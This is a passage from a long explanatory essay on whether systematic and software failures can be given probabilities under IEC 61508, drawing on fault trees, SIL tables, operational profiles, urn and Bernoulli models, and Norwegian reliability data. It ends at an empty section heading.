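# Whether design flaws and systematic failures can be assigned probabilities

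## Random and systematic failures, and how IEC 61508 treats each

Safety engineers divide failures into two kinds. A valve that sticks because its stem has corroded is a random hardware failure, since parts wear and nobody can predict exactly when a given part will fail. If a shutdown program doesn't respond to a dangerous pressure because a programmer typed the wrong limit, the failure is systematic. Every copy of the program contains the mistake from the first day and will fail to respond to the same pressure. Engineers routinely assign probabilities to random hardware failures, but they have argued for decades over whether anyone can do so for systematic failures.

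IEC 61508, the general international standard for safety systems built from electrical, electronic and programmable parts, settles that argument in one way. The International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) publishes it, and many industries have derived their own standards from it. It requires a calculated failure probability for hardware, but gives software a grade of confidence, called its "systematic capability", instead of a failure rate.

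A very small example shows how much hangs on this. A chemical plant has a protection system that must close a valve when the pressure in a vessel rises too high. The system has two identical channels, each with its own sensor, computer and valve, and either channel can shut the plant down alone. The hardware of each channel fails once in 1,000 demands, a demand being an occasion on which the system has to act. Both computers run the same program. A fault tree, which works backwards from an unwanted event to the combinations of causes that would bring it about, looks like this:

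```
Protection system fails on a demand
└── OR
    ├── AND
    │   ├── hardware of channel A fails    1 in 1,000
    │   └── hardware of channel B fails    1 in 1,000
    └── the shared program fails           s
```

The AND gate requires both events, so if the channels fail independently, their probabilities multiply to give 10⁻³ × 10⁻³ = 10⁻⁶. The OR gate requires only one branch, so the branches' probabilities approximately add when they are small. The whole system therefore fails with a probability of about 10⁻⁶ + s.

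Suppose, for illustration, that the program fails once in 10,000 demands. The total is then 101 failures per million demands, 100 of them from the program. The second channel made hardware failure a thousand times less likely but did not reduce software failures, because both computers make the same mistake on the same reading.

Suppose the engineers decline to give s a value because they think a programming mistake has no probability. If they drop that box from the tree, the sum is one in a million, the same as if they had set s to zero, even though the program can still fail. So the engineers need either a number for the box or some other argument that the program adds little to the hardware's contribution, and IEC 61508 relies on such an argument.

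The hardware term can be wrong too, because a flood or a power surge can take out both channels at once, and then multiplying their probabilities is a mistake. Engineers call the failure of several parts or copies from one shared cause a common-cause failure. If one hardware failure in twenty hits both channels, the hardware term rises from 1 in a million to about 51 in a million. Part 6 of the standard, IEC's *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems* (2010), has an annex for quantifying this effect. It covers only hardware-related causes, so it leaves out the program the channels share, even though any flaw in that program is present in both.

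Analysts use much larger fault trees of this kind in probabilistic risk assessment (PRA), a method that breaks an accident into contributing events, gives each a probability and combines the probabilities. If the plant contains computers, they have to account for the box marked s.

### Where the line runs

A fault is a defect in a system, such as a wrong line of code or a wrong requirement, that can lead to a failure. A failure is an event in which the system does not do what its users require. Usage varies between industries. *Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (Delseny, Gabreau and colleagues, 2021), a white paper from aerospace, rail and car engineers, follows the computer scientist Jean-Claude Laprie in reserving "fault" for the presumed cause. The distinction matters because a fault can lie dormant for years. A wrong pressure limit, for example, has no effect until the pressure passes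 it.

Part 4 of IEC 61508 defines a random hardware failure as one that occurs at a random time and results from one or more ways in which hardware can degrade. It defines a systematic failure as one with a deterministic link to a certain cause, which can be removed only by changing the design, manufacturing process, operating procedures, documents or something similar. *Reliability of Safety Systems*, Rausand's lecture slides from the Norwegian University of Science and Technology, classifies failures from ageing and excess stress as random, and those from design errors and faulty interactions as systematic. Human mistakes in specifying, building, installing and operating hardware are systematic under this scheme, so the class is much wider than software failures.

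Under IEC 61508, every software failure is systematic. Two notes in Part 4 divide all failures of a safety-related system into random hardware failures and systematic failures, and a program has no hardware to degrade. *IEC 61508 Modes of Operation, Bernoulli- and Poisson-Process Modelling*, a chapter on software statistics, makes this point but rejects some engineers' inference from it that statistics have no place in the study of software failure.

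Practitioners have criticized the definitions. On a mailing list for system safety specialists, Morgan (2018), in *Systematic and random error in systems*, objected that a stray photon can flip a bit in memory, which is a physically random event, without anything having degraded. She also asked how anyone could eliminate a failure by documenting it. Documentation can do so when it is the source of the failure. If a maintenance manual gives the wrong torque for a bolt, every bolt will be wrong until someone corrects the manual. The photon objection is harder to dismiss. In the same discussion, Ladkin (2018), in *Systematic and random error in systems*, pointed out that IEC's general vocabulary of dependability defines systematic failure differently from Part 4.

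*Are All Random Failures Systematic?*, a post on the chip maker Analog Devices' engineering blog, questions whether the failures engineers usually call random are distinct from systematic ones. Using a 3-volt capacitor where the circuit needed a 5-volt one is clearly a systematic failure. But wear-out can also be traced to the choice of a component that could not last in its environment, and early failures to inadequate screening at the factory. Even in the middle of a chip's life, when failures are rare, an investigation may find that a design change, such as a wider metal track, would have prevented the failure. The post does not settle where the boundary lies and calls the argument a bit academic, because the standard has measures against both kinds.

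That is fair as advice to a designer, but it suggests that "random" describes how engineers choose to treat a failure at least as much as how it happened. When thousands of similar valves in similar plants fail one at a time, a manufacturer can count the failures and get a stable rate, whatever the metallurgical cause of each, whereas a design mistake is present in all the valves.

### The standard's reason for the split

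According to notes to the two definitions in Part 4, the classes are treated differently because engineers can predict the failure rates arising from random hardware failures with reasonable accuracy, but not those arising from systematic failures. Engineers cannot easily foresee the events that lead to systematic failures.

ISO/TR 12489, a reliability document for the oil and gas industry, has a similar passage, which IADC Lexicon's *Random Failure* reproduces. Nobody can predict with certainty whether a random failure will occur, but its rate may be predictable, and "this allows probabilistic calculations". Systematic failures, by contrast, occur deterministically. Analog Devices quotes the companion definition, under which an engineer can reproduce a systematic failure at will by applying the same conditions again.

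These are two different reasons, though people often confuse them. The IEC notes are about what engineers can and cannot estimate accurately. Someone who accepts them could still think that a rough figure or an upper limit for software was worth having. The ISO wording is about how failures happen, and a reader could easily take it to mean that there is no probability to estimate. Much of the later dispute depends on which reason an engineer has in mind.

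### Safety integrity levels

A safety function is a complete protective action, such as sensing high pressure and closing the valve. Each safety function has one of four safety integrity levels (SILs), which specify how dependable it must be. SIL 4 is the most demanding. IEC 61508 ties each level to a band of failure probabilities or frequencies. A risk analysis of the plant sets the SIL, which is higher the worse the accident would be and the more often the plant would come near it without protection.

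| SIL | Low demand: average probability of dangerous failure on demand | High demand or continuous: average frequency of dangerous failure per hour |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 10⁻⁵ to below 10⁻⁴ | 10⁻⁹ to below 10⁻⁸ |
| 3 | 10⁻⁴ to below 10⁻³ | 10⁻⁸ to below 10⁻⁷ |
| 2 | 10⁻³ to below 10⁻² | 10⁻⁷ to below 10⁻⁶ |
| 1 | 10⁻² to below 10⁻¹ | 10⁻⁶ to below 10⁻⁵ |

The low-demand column is for functions that have to act no more than once a year, like the pressure shutdown. The other column is for functions that act more often or that keep the equipment safe continuously. Lundteigen and Rausand, in *Concepts and Requirements*, calculate that SIL 2 means fewer than one failure in 100 demands in the low-demand column and, counting a year as 10,000 hours, less than one failure in 100 years of operation in the other. They place isolation of oil wells at SIL 3 and critical railway signalling at SIL 4.

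*IEC 61508 Modes of Operation, Bernoulli- and Poisson-Process Modelling* explains that the lower limits restrict what anyone may claim under the standard, which is no better than one failure in 100,000 demands, or one in a billion hours. They do not require a SIL 4 function to fail at least once in 100,000 demands, as a literal reading would suggest. The same chapter also questions the word "frequency" in the right-hand column. A hundred million hours is more than 11,000 years, and few of the systems in question will ever accumulate that much operating time, even collectively, so the figure can hardly be a record of events.

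With the table to hand, the protection system from the beginning looks like this for different values of s:

| The program fails once in | Whole system: failures per million demands | Program's share | Band in the table |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 demands | 1,001 | 99.9% | SIL 2 |
| 10,000 demands | 101 | 99% | SIL 3 |
| 100,000 demands | 11 | 91% | SIL 4 |
| 1,000,000 demands | 2 | 50% | below the lowest limit |
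| (left out of the tree) | 1 | none | below the lowest limit |

The hardware is the same in every row. The system moves from one band to the next because of the probability of systematic failure, which IEC 61508 does not require anyone to estimate.

There is a further wrinkle in the low-demand column. Its quantity, which engineers write PFDavg, is an average over time, and the standard defines it as mean unavailability, roughly the share of the time during which the system could not respond if a demand came. That suits a valve. Nobody touches the valve between yearly tests, so a hidden failure stays hidden until the next one. If dangerous hidden failures arrive at a constant rate λ and the tests are a time τ apart, the chance that the valve is already dead climbs from about zero just after a test to about λτ just before the next, and averages about λτ/2. A rate of 2.3 × 10⁻⁷ per hour and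 a test every 8,760 hours give one in 1,000, the figure in the example. (If technicians test both channels on the same day, the weak periods coincide, and the hardware term goes up from 1 to about 1.3 in a million.)

A program does not corrode between tests; it is always ready to run, but it gives the wrong answer on certain readings. *IEC 61508 Modes of Operation, Bernoulli- and Poisson-Process Modelling* derives from the standard's definition the strange result that a program that restarts between demands is never unavailable, so its PFDavg is zero no matter how often it fails. This takes the definition very literally, since a note beneath it also counts failures that the demand itself provokes. But it shows how closely the official measure follows the behaviour of hardware. A plainer measure is the probability of failure on demand (pfd), the chance that a protective system fails when it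 has to act. The s in the fault tree is a pfd, which includes failures caused by wrong answers as well as those caused by dead valves.

### Systematic capability

The standard has no number for s, so it uses systematic capability (SC), a grade from SC 1 to SC 4, to keep the shared program from invalidating the claim. The second edition introduced the term in 2010.

The grade belongs to an element of a safety system, such as a sensor, a controller or a software package, whereas a SIL belongs to the whole protective action. Kenexis' *systematic safety integrity what you need to know*, a consultancy's guide, describes the grade as an attribute of a device. Silmetric's *Systematic Capability for Elements* (2014) likewise contrasts it with the systematic safety integrity that the standard requires of whole systems. An SC is a measure of confidence that the element is free enough of systematic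 faults to serve at a given SIL, for a specified function, provided that the buyer follows the element's safety manual. A controller graded for one use therefore has no grade for a use that its manual does not cover.

An element can earn its grade by any of three routes.

New products ordinarily take Route 1S, in which the developer follows the standard's requirements from specification through design, testing and modification. *Back to Basics 14 Systematic Capability*, published by exida, a company that certifies such products, divides this work into fault avoidance and fault control. Fault avoidance uses procedures to keep mistakes out of the design. Fault control uses mechanisms inside the product, such as a diagnostic that detects when software has stopped executing correctly, to catch the effects of mistakes that remain. Both must be stricter for a higher grade.

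Route 2S is for equipment that is "proven in use", and its criterion is close to the language of probability. The supplier uses a documented history of operation, under conditions close enough to the intended ones, to show that dangerous systematic faults are unlikely enough for the SIL in question.

Route 3S is for existing software that was not developed to the standard. An assessor collects evidence about its specification, design and verification, and judges whether the evidence makes up for the missing development record.

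On Route 1S, much of the work for software consists of following the tables in Part 3, which list techniques for each stage of development and mark them as recommended or highly recommended for each SIL. Lundteigen and Rausand give as examples formal or semi-formal methods for the specification, a modular design, fault detection, a suitable choice of programming language, and static and dynamic testing. The tables also include probabilistic testing as one technique among many. The annexes to Part 6 likewise treat hardware and software differently. One shows how to calculate the probability of hardware failure, and another works through the software tables for SIL 2 and SIL 3 without calculating any probability for the software.

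Peter Ladkin, a system safety specialist who has long taken part in standards work, writes in *What do we know about software reliability?* (2020) that the standard deliberately ignores probabilities of systematic failure, in hardware as well as software. The subject is controversial, and he says the standard "finessed" it by using SC. Roughly, a developer who has used more of the techniques can claim a higher SC. Ladkin thinks the general idea is "sort of right". In his view, code written in SPARK, a language designed so that its users can prove things about their programs, and then passed through verified compilers deserves more trust than code from a contractor whose work nobody checked. But he objects that the tables are "check-boxy" because they record whether a team used formal methods and leave out how, why and on what.

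Redundancy can also raise the claimed SC. A designer may claim SC N+1 for two SC N elements together if a systematic fault in one makes the safety function fail only in combination with a second fault in the other. The two elements must be sufficiently independent, and the designer must justify this with an analysis of common-cause failures. Redundancy can raise the claim by only one step, so three or four SC 2 elements together still reach only SC 3, and designers may not pair up redundant pairs to claim a higher SC.

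The protection system in the example fails the test because its two channels run the same program, so one software fault defeats both. The pair therefore keeps the grade of a single channel. If two teams had written different programs, each at SC 2, and an analysis had shown that the programs were unlikely to share faults, the designer could claim SC 3. In the hardware branch, by contrast, a second channel cut the failure probability by a factor of a thousand. The rule gives modest credit for diversity, in whole steps, which is probably wise when no one has a figure for how often two programs fail together.

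A certificate reading "SC 3" means that an assessor has accepted the element for use in safety functions up to SIL 3, as far as systematic faults are concerned. An SC 2 element would not be enough on its own for that purpose. The certificate does not guarantee that the element is free of faults or that it fails less than once in 1,000 demands, which is where the SIL 3 band starts. Two SC 3 products could differ a great deal in how often they fail. The certificate is also not enough by itself for a SIL 3 claim. Lundteigen and Rausand divide a SIL requirement into hardware, software and systematic integrity, and a function must reach the level in all three. A SIL 3 label therefore rests on a calculation for the hardware and, for everything else, on a judgement about how people did their work.

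### A probability without a number

Part 4 of the standard defines safety integrity as the probability that a safety-related system will satisfactorily perform its safety functions under stated conditions over a stated time. It defines software safety integrity as the part of safety integrity that relates to dangerous systematic failures attributable to software. Since safety integrity is a probability, software safety integrity would seem to be one too, or at least a contribution to one, yet the standard does not require a figure for it.

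Ladkin and Littlewood (2015), in *Practical Statistical Evaluation of Critical Software*, treat this as a real gap. A SIL comes with a reliability requirement, and software that carries out part of the safety function inherits a share of that requirement. To show that the function reaches its SIL, someone must therefore show that the software meets its share. Ladkin and Littlewood think such demonstrations should be routine, but they know of very few that have satisfied an assessor.

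The fault tree supports their logic. A system cannot fail less often than the program on which both its channels depend, so a limit on the system's failure rate is also a limit on s. A SIL 4 target allows fewer than 100 failures per million demands. Hardware accounts for 1 of these, which leaves fewer than 99 for the software. The fault tree does not establish whether anyone can show that a program meets this limit.

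Defenders of the standard can reply that SIL was never meant to be only a reliability target. Lundteigen and Rausand ask why SILs are needed at all when one could just specify such a target. They answer that PFDavg and its hourly counterpart mainly cover hardware, while errors in specifications, programs, installation and maintenance also cause systems to fail. The SIL rules are meant to make the effect of these non-random causes negligible. This is a sensible division of labour, and probably the best account of what the tables are for. But "negligible" here means small relative to the hardware figure, such as one in a million, so the calculation rests on an assumption about the size of the failures it leaves out. Counting the techniques that a team used does not by itself show that this assumption is true.

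The IEC itself has not defined safety integrity level (SIL) consistently. *Safety integrity level* (2017), an entry in its online vocabulary, Electropedia, defines SIL as a number for the required degree of confidence that a system will meet its safety functions "with respect to systematic failures". The entry comes from a railway communication standard. Its definition is close to what IEC 61508 calls systematic capability and does not involve bands of failure rates.

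IEC 61508 does include a statistical method for assessing software. Annex D of Part 7 describes how to infer the integrity of pre-developed software from its operating record, by treating demands or hours of use as repeated trials. The annex is informative, meaning it offers guidance and imposes no requirement. It describes itself as "initial guidelines" and restricts its techniques to people competent in statistical analysis. Ladkin and Littlewood find this restriction odd, because the annex contains much less than such people learn in a basic course. They call its information sparse and at times misleading.

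They worry that Annex D is easy to misuse. Assessors have told Ladkin that a sizeable number of developers want to put in their logged hours and read off that their software is good for SIL 2, 3 or 4. This usually does not work, because the conditions that the mathematics needs do not hold. Annex D is the only place where the standard's committee allowed a number for software. It is optional and covers only existing software, although the two authors note that the mathematics is identical for new software.

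### Aircraft and cars

Standards in other industries treat hardware and software much as IEC 61508 does, letting engineers calculate failure rates for hardware but judging software by how it was developed. DO-178C, the standard for software in civil aircraft, sorts software into levels A to E by how bad the consequences of its failure would be, and a higher level means more objectives for the developers to meet. It states explicitly that developing software to a given level does not imply a failure rate for it, and that safety analysts cannot use the levels as they use hardware failure rates. Neither IEC 61508 nor ISO 26262, the standard for road vehicles, gives such an explicit warning, and the SIL bands in IEC 61508 make the mistake easy. ISO 26262 has its own integrity levels, ASIL A to D, and sets numerical targets for random hardware failures, such as less than one in a hundred million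 hours for ASIL D. Its part on software, like that of IEC 61508, works through tables of methods.

### The third edition

The 2010 edition of IEC 61508 is due for replacement. In February 2025, IEC sent the draft of the new Part 4, *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems* (2025), to national committees for comment and vote. On 1 June 2026, it registered the final text of Part 3, on software, for formal approval, and voting closes on 13 November 2026. The 61508 Association, a British industry group whose members help to revise the standard, expects the new edition in early 2027 (*Standards Development*).

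The published lists of changes show refinements but no change of principle. In Part 1, IEC (2026) clarifies the difference between the SIL that a function requires and the SC that an element has achieved, presumably because users have confused them. The scope of Part 1 now also mentions artificial intelligence, as a class of software technology, alongside human factors and security. The requirements on these topics are limited to the hazard and risk analysis, with pointers to guidance elsewhere. The draft of Part 4 adds corresponding definitions. Part 2 adds requirements on common-cause failures, according to IEC's summary.

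IEC (2026) describes two changes that bear more directly on previously used software. Part 3 will incorporate a separate 2016 specification on reusing existing software and extend it to SC 3 and SC 4, giving such software a defined path to the higher grades. Part 7 will keep Annex D but revise its treatment of "proven in use", with new wording, explanations and examples. None of these lists includes a failure rate for software in general.

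## The case that software failures have a probability

Both sides in the dispute accept that if a program fails on a particular input, it will fail on that input every time until someone removes the fault. Many engineers infer that software failures have no probability, and a few researchers have argued for decades that this inference is wrong. One of them, Bev Littlewood of the Centre for Software Reliability at City University in London, published his first paper on the subject in 1973. He was still making the case in 2015 on the system safety mailing list, where his paper with Ladkin on Annex D had provoked fierce protests.

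Littlewood and Strigini (2000), in *Software Reliability and Dependability*, call the word "systematic" somewhat misleading. It correctly describes the fault mechanism, which is how a fault causes a failure when the wrong input arrives. But people who rely on a system care about the failure process, which is the series of failures they will see over months and years of use. Nobody can predict exactly which inputs will arrive in that time. Nor does anybody know which untried inputs would make the program fail, because developers who knew that would fix the fault. Therefore, as Littlewood (2015) told one critic in *Software reliability (or whatever you would prefer to call it)*, "the software encounters faults randomly, so the software fails randomly".

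Littlewood and Strigini conclude that the mathematics of reliability is as appropriate for software as for hardware and human operators. A designer can therefore set a single probability target for a system that might fail because of a worn valve, an operator's slip or a coding error. Littlewood and Strigini also hold that only probability can represent this kind of uncertainty. This claim is the easiest to contest, because people are uncertain about many things they would never put a number on. But in the protection system's fault tree, declining to assign a probability to software failure has the same effect as assigning it zero.

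### Deterministic does not mean predictable

The opposing argument is that software executes deterministically, so chance plays no part in it and statistics cannot apply. In *Deterministic v Stochastic Behaviour of Software*, Ladkin, Thimbleby and Thomas (2024) begin their reply by explaining what "deterministic" means. An instruction such as "add 1 to x" turns each possible state of the computer's memory into exactly one new state. If every instruction in a program works this way, the starting state and the inputs determine everything that happens afterwards, though whether anyone can predict it is a separate question.

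A pseudo-random number generator, for example, is deterministic because it always returns the same number for the same input. Yet its designers make sure that nobody can predict the number with a reasonable amount of computing, except by running the generator.

Ladkin and his co-authors take another example from chaos theory. The rule, which the biologist Robert May studied, repeatedly replaces a number x with λx(1 − x). With λ = 4 and x between 0 and 1, a small error in x roughly doubles at each step on average, so an error of one part in a billion makes the result unpredictable after about thirty steps. A program that applies the rule a million times and then reports whether x is below 0.5 will print the same answer on every run from the same starting value, but a person who knows that value only to nine decimal places cannot predict the answer. Because computers round numbers, the printed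 answer may also be mathematically wrong.

Their best example is a die thrown by a robot hand in a closed room without draughts. The die's position, speed and spin at release, together with the movement of the air, determine which face will come up. A spectator who films the release and has a fast enough computer can work out the result before the die lands, so for her it is not a game of chance. It is one for spectators who know only that the speed, spin and other conditions lie within certain ranges. If those ranges are wide, each face comes up in a sixth of the possible throws, but if they are very narrow, one face may come up nearly every time. The probability of one-sixth therefore depends on the range of throws as well as on the die.

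A die obeys Newton's laws, but each face is still given a probability of one-sixth. Anyone who accepts this needs a reason other than determinism for rejecting a probability of failure for a program.

Ladkin and colleagues also describe a game in which people guess how many orange Smarties are in a jar. The number is already fixed, but the players can still bet on it. In 1926 Frank Ramsey, a Cambridge philosopher and mathematician, showed how to treat the odds that a person will accept as a probability. Such a probability is a degree of belief. It measures how confident someone is in a claim rather than how often an event occurs. Both kinds of probability apply to software. A program's pfd describes how often it fails in use, as in the example of the die. An engineer can also have a degree of belief about the pfd's value, such as confidence that the program fails less than once in 10,000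 demands, which is like a bet on the Smarties.

Real systems are also less deterministic than the objection assumes. Ladkin and his co-authors list some of the conditions for full determinism: the hardware must have no intermittent faults, the system must keep no data from earlier runs and use no clock, and the program must contain no race conditions, where the result depends on which of two operations finishes first. Race conditions in the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine, killed patients. Few complex systems meet all these conditions, but the argument from the die would work even for a program that did.

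### The failure region and the operational profile

To turn this into a number, take a program that has to respond to demands. Its input space is the set of everything that it could receive on a demand. Its failure region is the part of the input space on which it responds wrongly. Since the program is deterministic, each input lies either inside the region or outside it, and stays there until someone changes the code. The operational profile gives the probability that a demand will bring each input. The pfd is the total probability that the profile gives to the failure region:

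```
pfd = sum of Q(i) over every input i in F

F    = the failure region
Q(i) = the probability of input i under the operational profile
```

Suppose the shutdown program ought to close the valve at 40 bar when the plant is running, and at 30 bar during start-up, when the vessel is cold and its steel is more brittle. The programmer typed 33 for the start-up limit. The failure region then consists of the start-up demands on which the pressure peaks between 30 and 33 bar. (If the pressure climbs past 33 bar, the valve closes slightly late. Assume that this is still soon enough.)

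Three plants buy the program. Plant A runs for years without stopping, so only 1% of its demands come during start-up. Plant B works in batches, and half of its demands come during start-up. In both plants, one start-up demand in 100 peaks between 30 and 33 bar. Plant C warms the vessel before raising the pressure, so it has no cold start-up demands.

| Kind of demand | Program's response | Plant A | Plant B | Plant C |
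|---|---|---|---|---|
| Running, above 40 bar | closes the valve | 99% | 50% | 100% |
| Start-up, peak above 33 bar | closes the valve | 0.99% | 49.5% | 0 |
| Start-up, peak between 30 and 33 bar | does nothing | 0.01% | 0.5% | 0 |
| **pfd of the program** | | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 200 | 0 |
| **Whole system, failures per million demands** | | 101 | 5,001 | 1 |

The last row adds the one failure per million from the two hardware channels. The three plants run identical code, yet plant A's system falls in the SIL 3 band, plant B's falls in the SIL 2 band, and plant C's pfd is below the lowest limit in the standard's table. A supplier who measured the pfd at plant A and quoted it for the product would understate plant B's pfd by a factor of 50. The code at plant C still contains the wrong limit, which will matter if someone changes the warming procedure.

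Estimating how often a program will fail requires knowing the profile, and a count of its faults can't replace that. Littlewood and Strigini point out that some faults contribute far more to unreliability than others. A program with twenty faults, each of which causes a failure once in ten million demands, fails once in 500,000 demands if the faults do not overlap. It fails one-fiftieth as often as the shutdown program at plant A, whose only fault is a mistyped number.

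Someone also has to decide what counts as a wrong response. One way is to compare the program's output with its specification, but the specification may itself be wrong. Littlewood and Strigini prefer to define failure by the system's effect on its user. In *Software reliability (or whatever you would prefer to call it)*, a message in the same discussion as Littlewood's, Ricque (2015) pointed out that a probability of system failure lumps together failures that occur because the code departs from the specification, because the specification overlooked a situation, or because the hardware misbehaves. The combined figure is the one that matters to people who live near the plant, but an engineer who wants to reduce it still has to find out which cause contributes most.

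For a given program, definition of failure and profile, then, the pfd has a definite value, though it may be large and unknown. Systematic failures therefore do have a probability to estimate, even if the ISO wording can be read to mean otherwise. This does not address the reason given in IEC's notes, which is that engineers cannot predict the rates accurately. Littlewood himself conceded that before a system enters service, developers will probably never be able to claim a failure probability of 10⁻⁹ per hour, the figure engineers usually take as the requirement for catastrophic failures in airliners.

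When software has been in service long enough, its failure rate can be estimated from the records. Littlewood and Strigini cite an estimate of 4 × 10⁻⁸ per hour for potentially safety-related functions in some control and monitoring systems. Another estimate, based on the US aviation authority's records, put failure rates between 10⁻⁷ and 10⁻⁸ for avionics software whose failures had led the authority to issue airworthiness directives. This estimate was tentative because trustworthy data were so hard to extract. Both figures became available only after very long use, but a regulator needs the assurance before a system enters service.

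### The urn

Ladkin (2015), in *Software, the Urn Model, and Failure*, describes the model using an urn of coloured balls, a device Jacob Bernoulli analysed in a book of 1713. Each ball carries the number of an input. It is white if the program succeeds on that input and black if it fails, and its colour never changes. The more common an input is, the more balls carry its number. A demand corresponds to drawing a ball without looking, noting its colour, putting it back and stirring.

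An urn for plant A could hold 10,000 balls: 9,900 white ones for demands while the plant is running, 99 white ones for start-up demands with higher peaks, and one black ball. Plant B's urn could hold only 200 balls, with 100 white ones for running, 99 white ones for the start-up peaks, and one black. The same rule assigns the colours in both urns. Drawing the black ball has a probability even though the colours are fixed, because the draw is random.

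Putting each ball back keeps the chance of drawing the black ball from plant A's urn at 1 in 10,000. If the person drawing kept the white balls, the chance would rise to 1 in 9,999 after the first draw and continue rising until only the black ball was left.

Ladkin fills his urn with one ball for each past run of the program, marked with that run's input and result. Draws from the urn then follow the same proportions as the history. They are a guide to future runs only if future inputs arrive in similar proportions, so plant A's history would be of little use to plant B.

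Ladkin used the picture to correct a reliability expert who had argued, in a paper for a German standards committee, that the figures in Annex D hold only when every input is equally likely. Ladkin replied that any method for drawing a conclusion about the black balls from a run of white ones uses only the colours, so it works the same way whether an input has one ball or a thousand. The expert had also restricted the method to software that uses no internal memory. Ladkin held that a program may use any amount of memory during a run, provided that every run begins from the same state.

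The urn also works for a program that is not deterministic. If one of its steps can turn out in several ways, the same input may succeed on one run and fail on the next, so that input has balls of both colours. Ladkin thinks his reasoning extends to such programs, although if many steps are like this, the number of possible outcomes could become too large to analyse.

A more practical worry is that the colours may be recorded wrongly. Ladkin imagines a blind person who draws the balls and calls out "white" or "black" at random. About half the calls will be "black", even if every ball in the urn is white. The mathematics assumes that someone detects every failure. In a real plant, people overlook failures or another part of the system masks them, so the program seems more reliable than it is.

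### When runs of a program form a Bernoulli process

Draws from the urn form a Bernoulli process, a series of independent trials that each have the same chance of failure. Ladkin's *Evaluating Software Execution as a Bernoulli Process* (2022) explains when a program's runs also form one. The paper replies to Daniels and Tudor, who reject the whole approach. Its example is a simplified version of the device that shuts down a nuclear reactor in an emergency. British regulations require a statistical evaluation of such systems, and Littlewood and Strigini report that some nuclear protection systems must have a probability of failure on demand (pfd) of one in 10,000.

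The device monitors one input line. If the signal stays high for a set period, the reactor is in an abnormal state and the device must issue a shutdown command. After each command, the device resets all its registers and memory to zero before it goes back into service.

A Bernoulli process needs a clear definition of a trial, with a beginning, an end and two possible outcomes. Here a trial begins with the device in its reset state. The signal then stays high for the set period, and the device either issues the command or fails to. The probability that the software works "when it is running" would be too vague. Ladkin compares this with asking how likely a healthy man of sixty is to die while taking two steps forward. That question has no useful answer without a starting point, because he will almost certainly die if he starts on the parapet of a 50-storey building and almost certainly survive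 if he starts on his own lawn.

Each trial must also be independent of the earlier ones, which is plausible because the program is reset before each run. Suppose the program is never reset and adds 3 on every run to a one-byte counter, which can hold values up to 255. After 85 successful runs the counter stands at 255, and on the 86th it overflows and the program fails. The chance of failure is zero for 85 runs and then 100%, so the runs are not a Bernoulli process, and the 85 successes give no warning. With a reset before each run, the counter never goes above 3.

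A reset clears the device's memory but has no effect on the plant. If a leak causes three demands in one afternoon, their inputs will probably be similar, and a program that fails on the first may well fail on the others. Anyone using the model therefore also has to argue, from knowledge of the plant, that demands are separate enough to be treated as independent.

The last condition is a constant chance of failure, which requires the operational profile to stay the same. According to Ladkin, regulators, manufacturers and operators believe after decades of experience that they understand the shutdown device's environment very well. In other fields, people may not even know what the inputs are. He retells the story of a North Sea trial in which a team jammed the satellite navigation signals around a ship, and the ship's radar stopped working. The manufacturer told the team that the radar did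 not use satellite navigation, but one small component turned out to take its timing from the satellites. Nobody who tested the radar could have included the signal in its operational profile, because nobody knew it was an input.

Even the shutdown device does not fully fit the model. It might issue a command at any moment when nothing is wrong, so these failures have no separate trials to count. Ladkin would treat them as a process in continuous time. The usual choice is a Poisson process, in which failures occur independently at a constant average rate per hour. Littlewood claims only that the two models are plausible for many systems, and says they clearly do not apply to all. If a system does not meet the conditions, its developers cannot use the results.

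### Design mistakes inside hardware failure rates

The hardware failure rates that engineers treat as random often include failures caused by mistakes in design, installation and maintenance, so engineers already put numbers on systematic failures.

The clearest evidence comes from Norway's oil and gas industry, which widely uses the PDS method (a Norwegian acronym for the reliability of safety instrumented systems). The research institute SINTEF develops it with oil companies and equipment suppliers. Hauge, Lundteigen and colleagues (2009), in *Reliability Prediction Method for Safety Instrumented Systems*, keep IEC 61508's two classes of failure but aim to quantify both as far as possible. Their category of systematic failures covers software faults, other design errors such as a valve actuator that is too weak, and installation errors such as a valve fitted the wrong way round. It also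 covers stress beyond the design limits, such as unexpected sand from a well, and operating errors such as leaving a sensor switched out after maintenance. Hauge and colleagues admit that some failures are hard to classify because ageing can be difficult to tell from excessive stress.

Their main reason is that a calculation made at the design stage should match the protection the plant will actually get. Manufacturers often predict failure rates ten or more times lower than those plants have observed, partly because manufacturers leave out failures they blame on the user. Rates taken from operating records already include at least some systematic failures. Hauge and colleagues add that IEC 61508 itself quantifies some systematic failures through its method for common-cause failures. In their scheme, random hardware failures are independent of one another, so a failure in which one cause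 disables several components is generally systematic.

PDS includes a systematic failure in the same failure rate as wear if a routine test would reveal it, as with a detector that someone left switched off. Routine tests miss other systematic failures, which appear only on a real demand. For example, a valve may close in a test but lack the force to close against full process pressure, or a program update may introduce an error that the tests never trigger. For these failures, the analyst adds a separate probability to the total. This probability has the same role as s in the fault tree, and engineers in an industry that follows IEC 61508 have been using it for years.

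Hokstad and Corneliussen, also at SINTEF, had earlier found some of the standard's basic concepts and methods for quantifying loss of safety "somewhat confusing" (*Loss of safety assessment and the IEC 61508 standard*, 2004). They proposed clarifications to the standard's classification of failures and a new model of common-cause failure. They also wrote SINTEF's published extract from the *PDS Method Handbook, 2003 Edition*.

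The method's companion data handbook, *Reliability Data for Safety Equipment* (Ottermo, Hauge and Håbrekke, 2021), gives failure rates that do not separate random from systematic causes. The rates draw on more than three billion operating hours of equipment above the waterline and about thirty thousand maintenance records that specialists classified by hand. To get the random part alone, a user has to multiply the rate by an estimated fraction, which the handbook supplies with a warning that it depends heavily on the facility.

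For level transmitters, which measure how full a vessel is, Ottermo and colleagues count 57 dangerous hidden failures in 30 million hours, or 1.9 per million hours, more than double the rate in the 2013 edition. They attribute the rise mainly to having more data and to the difficulty of measuring levels, especially in complex applications, which bring systematic failures. The rate also varies between facilities. One recorded 1.1 failures per million hours and another 5.3, but these figures rest on only seven and five failures, so chance may explain part of the gap. As with the shutdown program at plants A and B, a rate measured in one place may be a poor guide to the rate in another.

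So a hardware failure rate is partly a count of human mistakes, and engineers use it anyway. Which failures get a number is largely a convention. Hauge and colleagues still find the IEC's choice understandable, because rates of systematic failure are hard to predict and differ between applications. Hardware and software also differ in how the mistakes are spread. The handbook's figure for level transmitters covers 542 instruments that different people installed, calibrated and maintained, and their different mistakes average out into a rate. If 542 plants installed the shutdown program, their combined records would show how often different profiles trigger its one wrong limit, but not what mistakes another programming team might make.

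## The case that design errors have no failure rate

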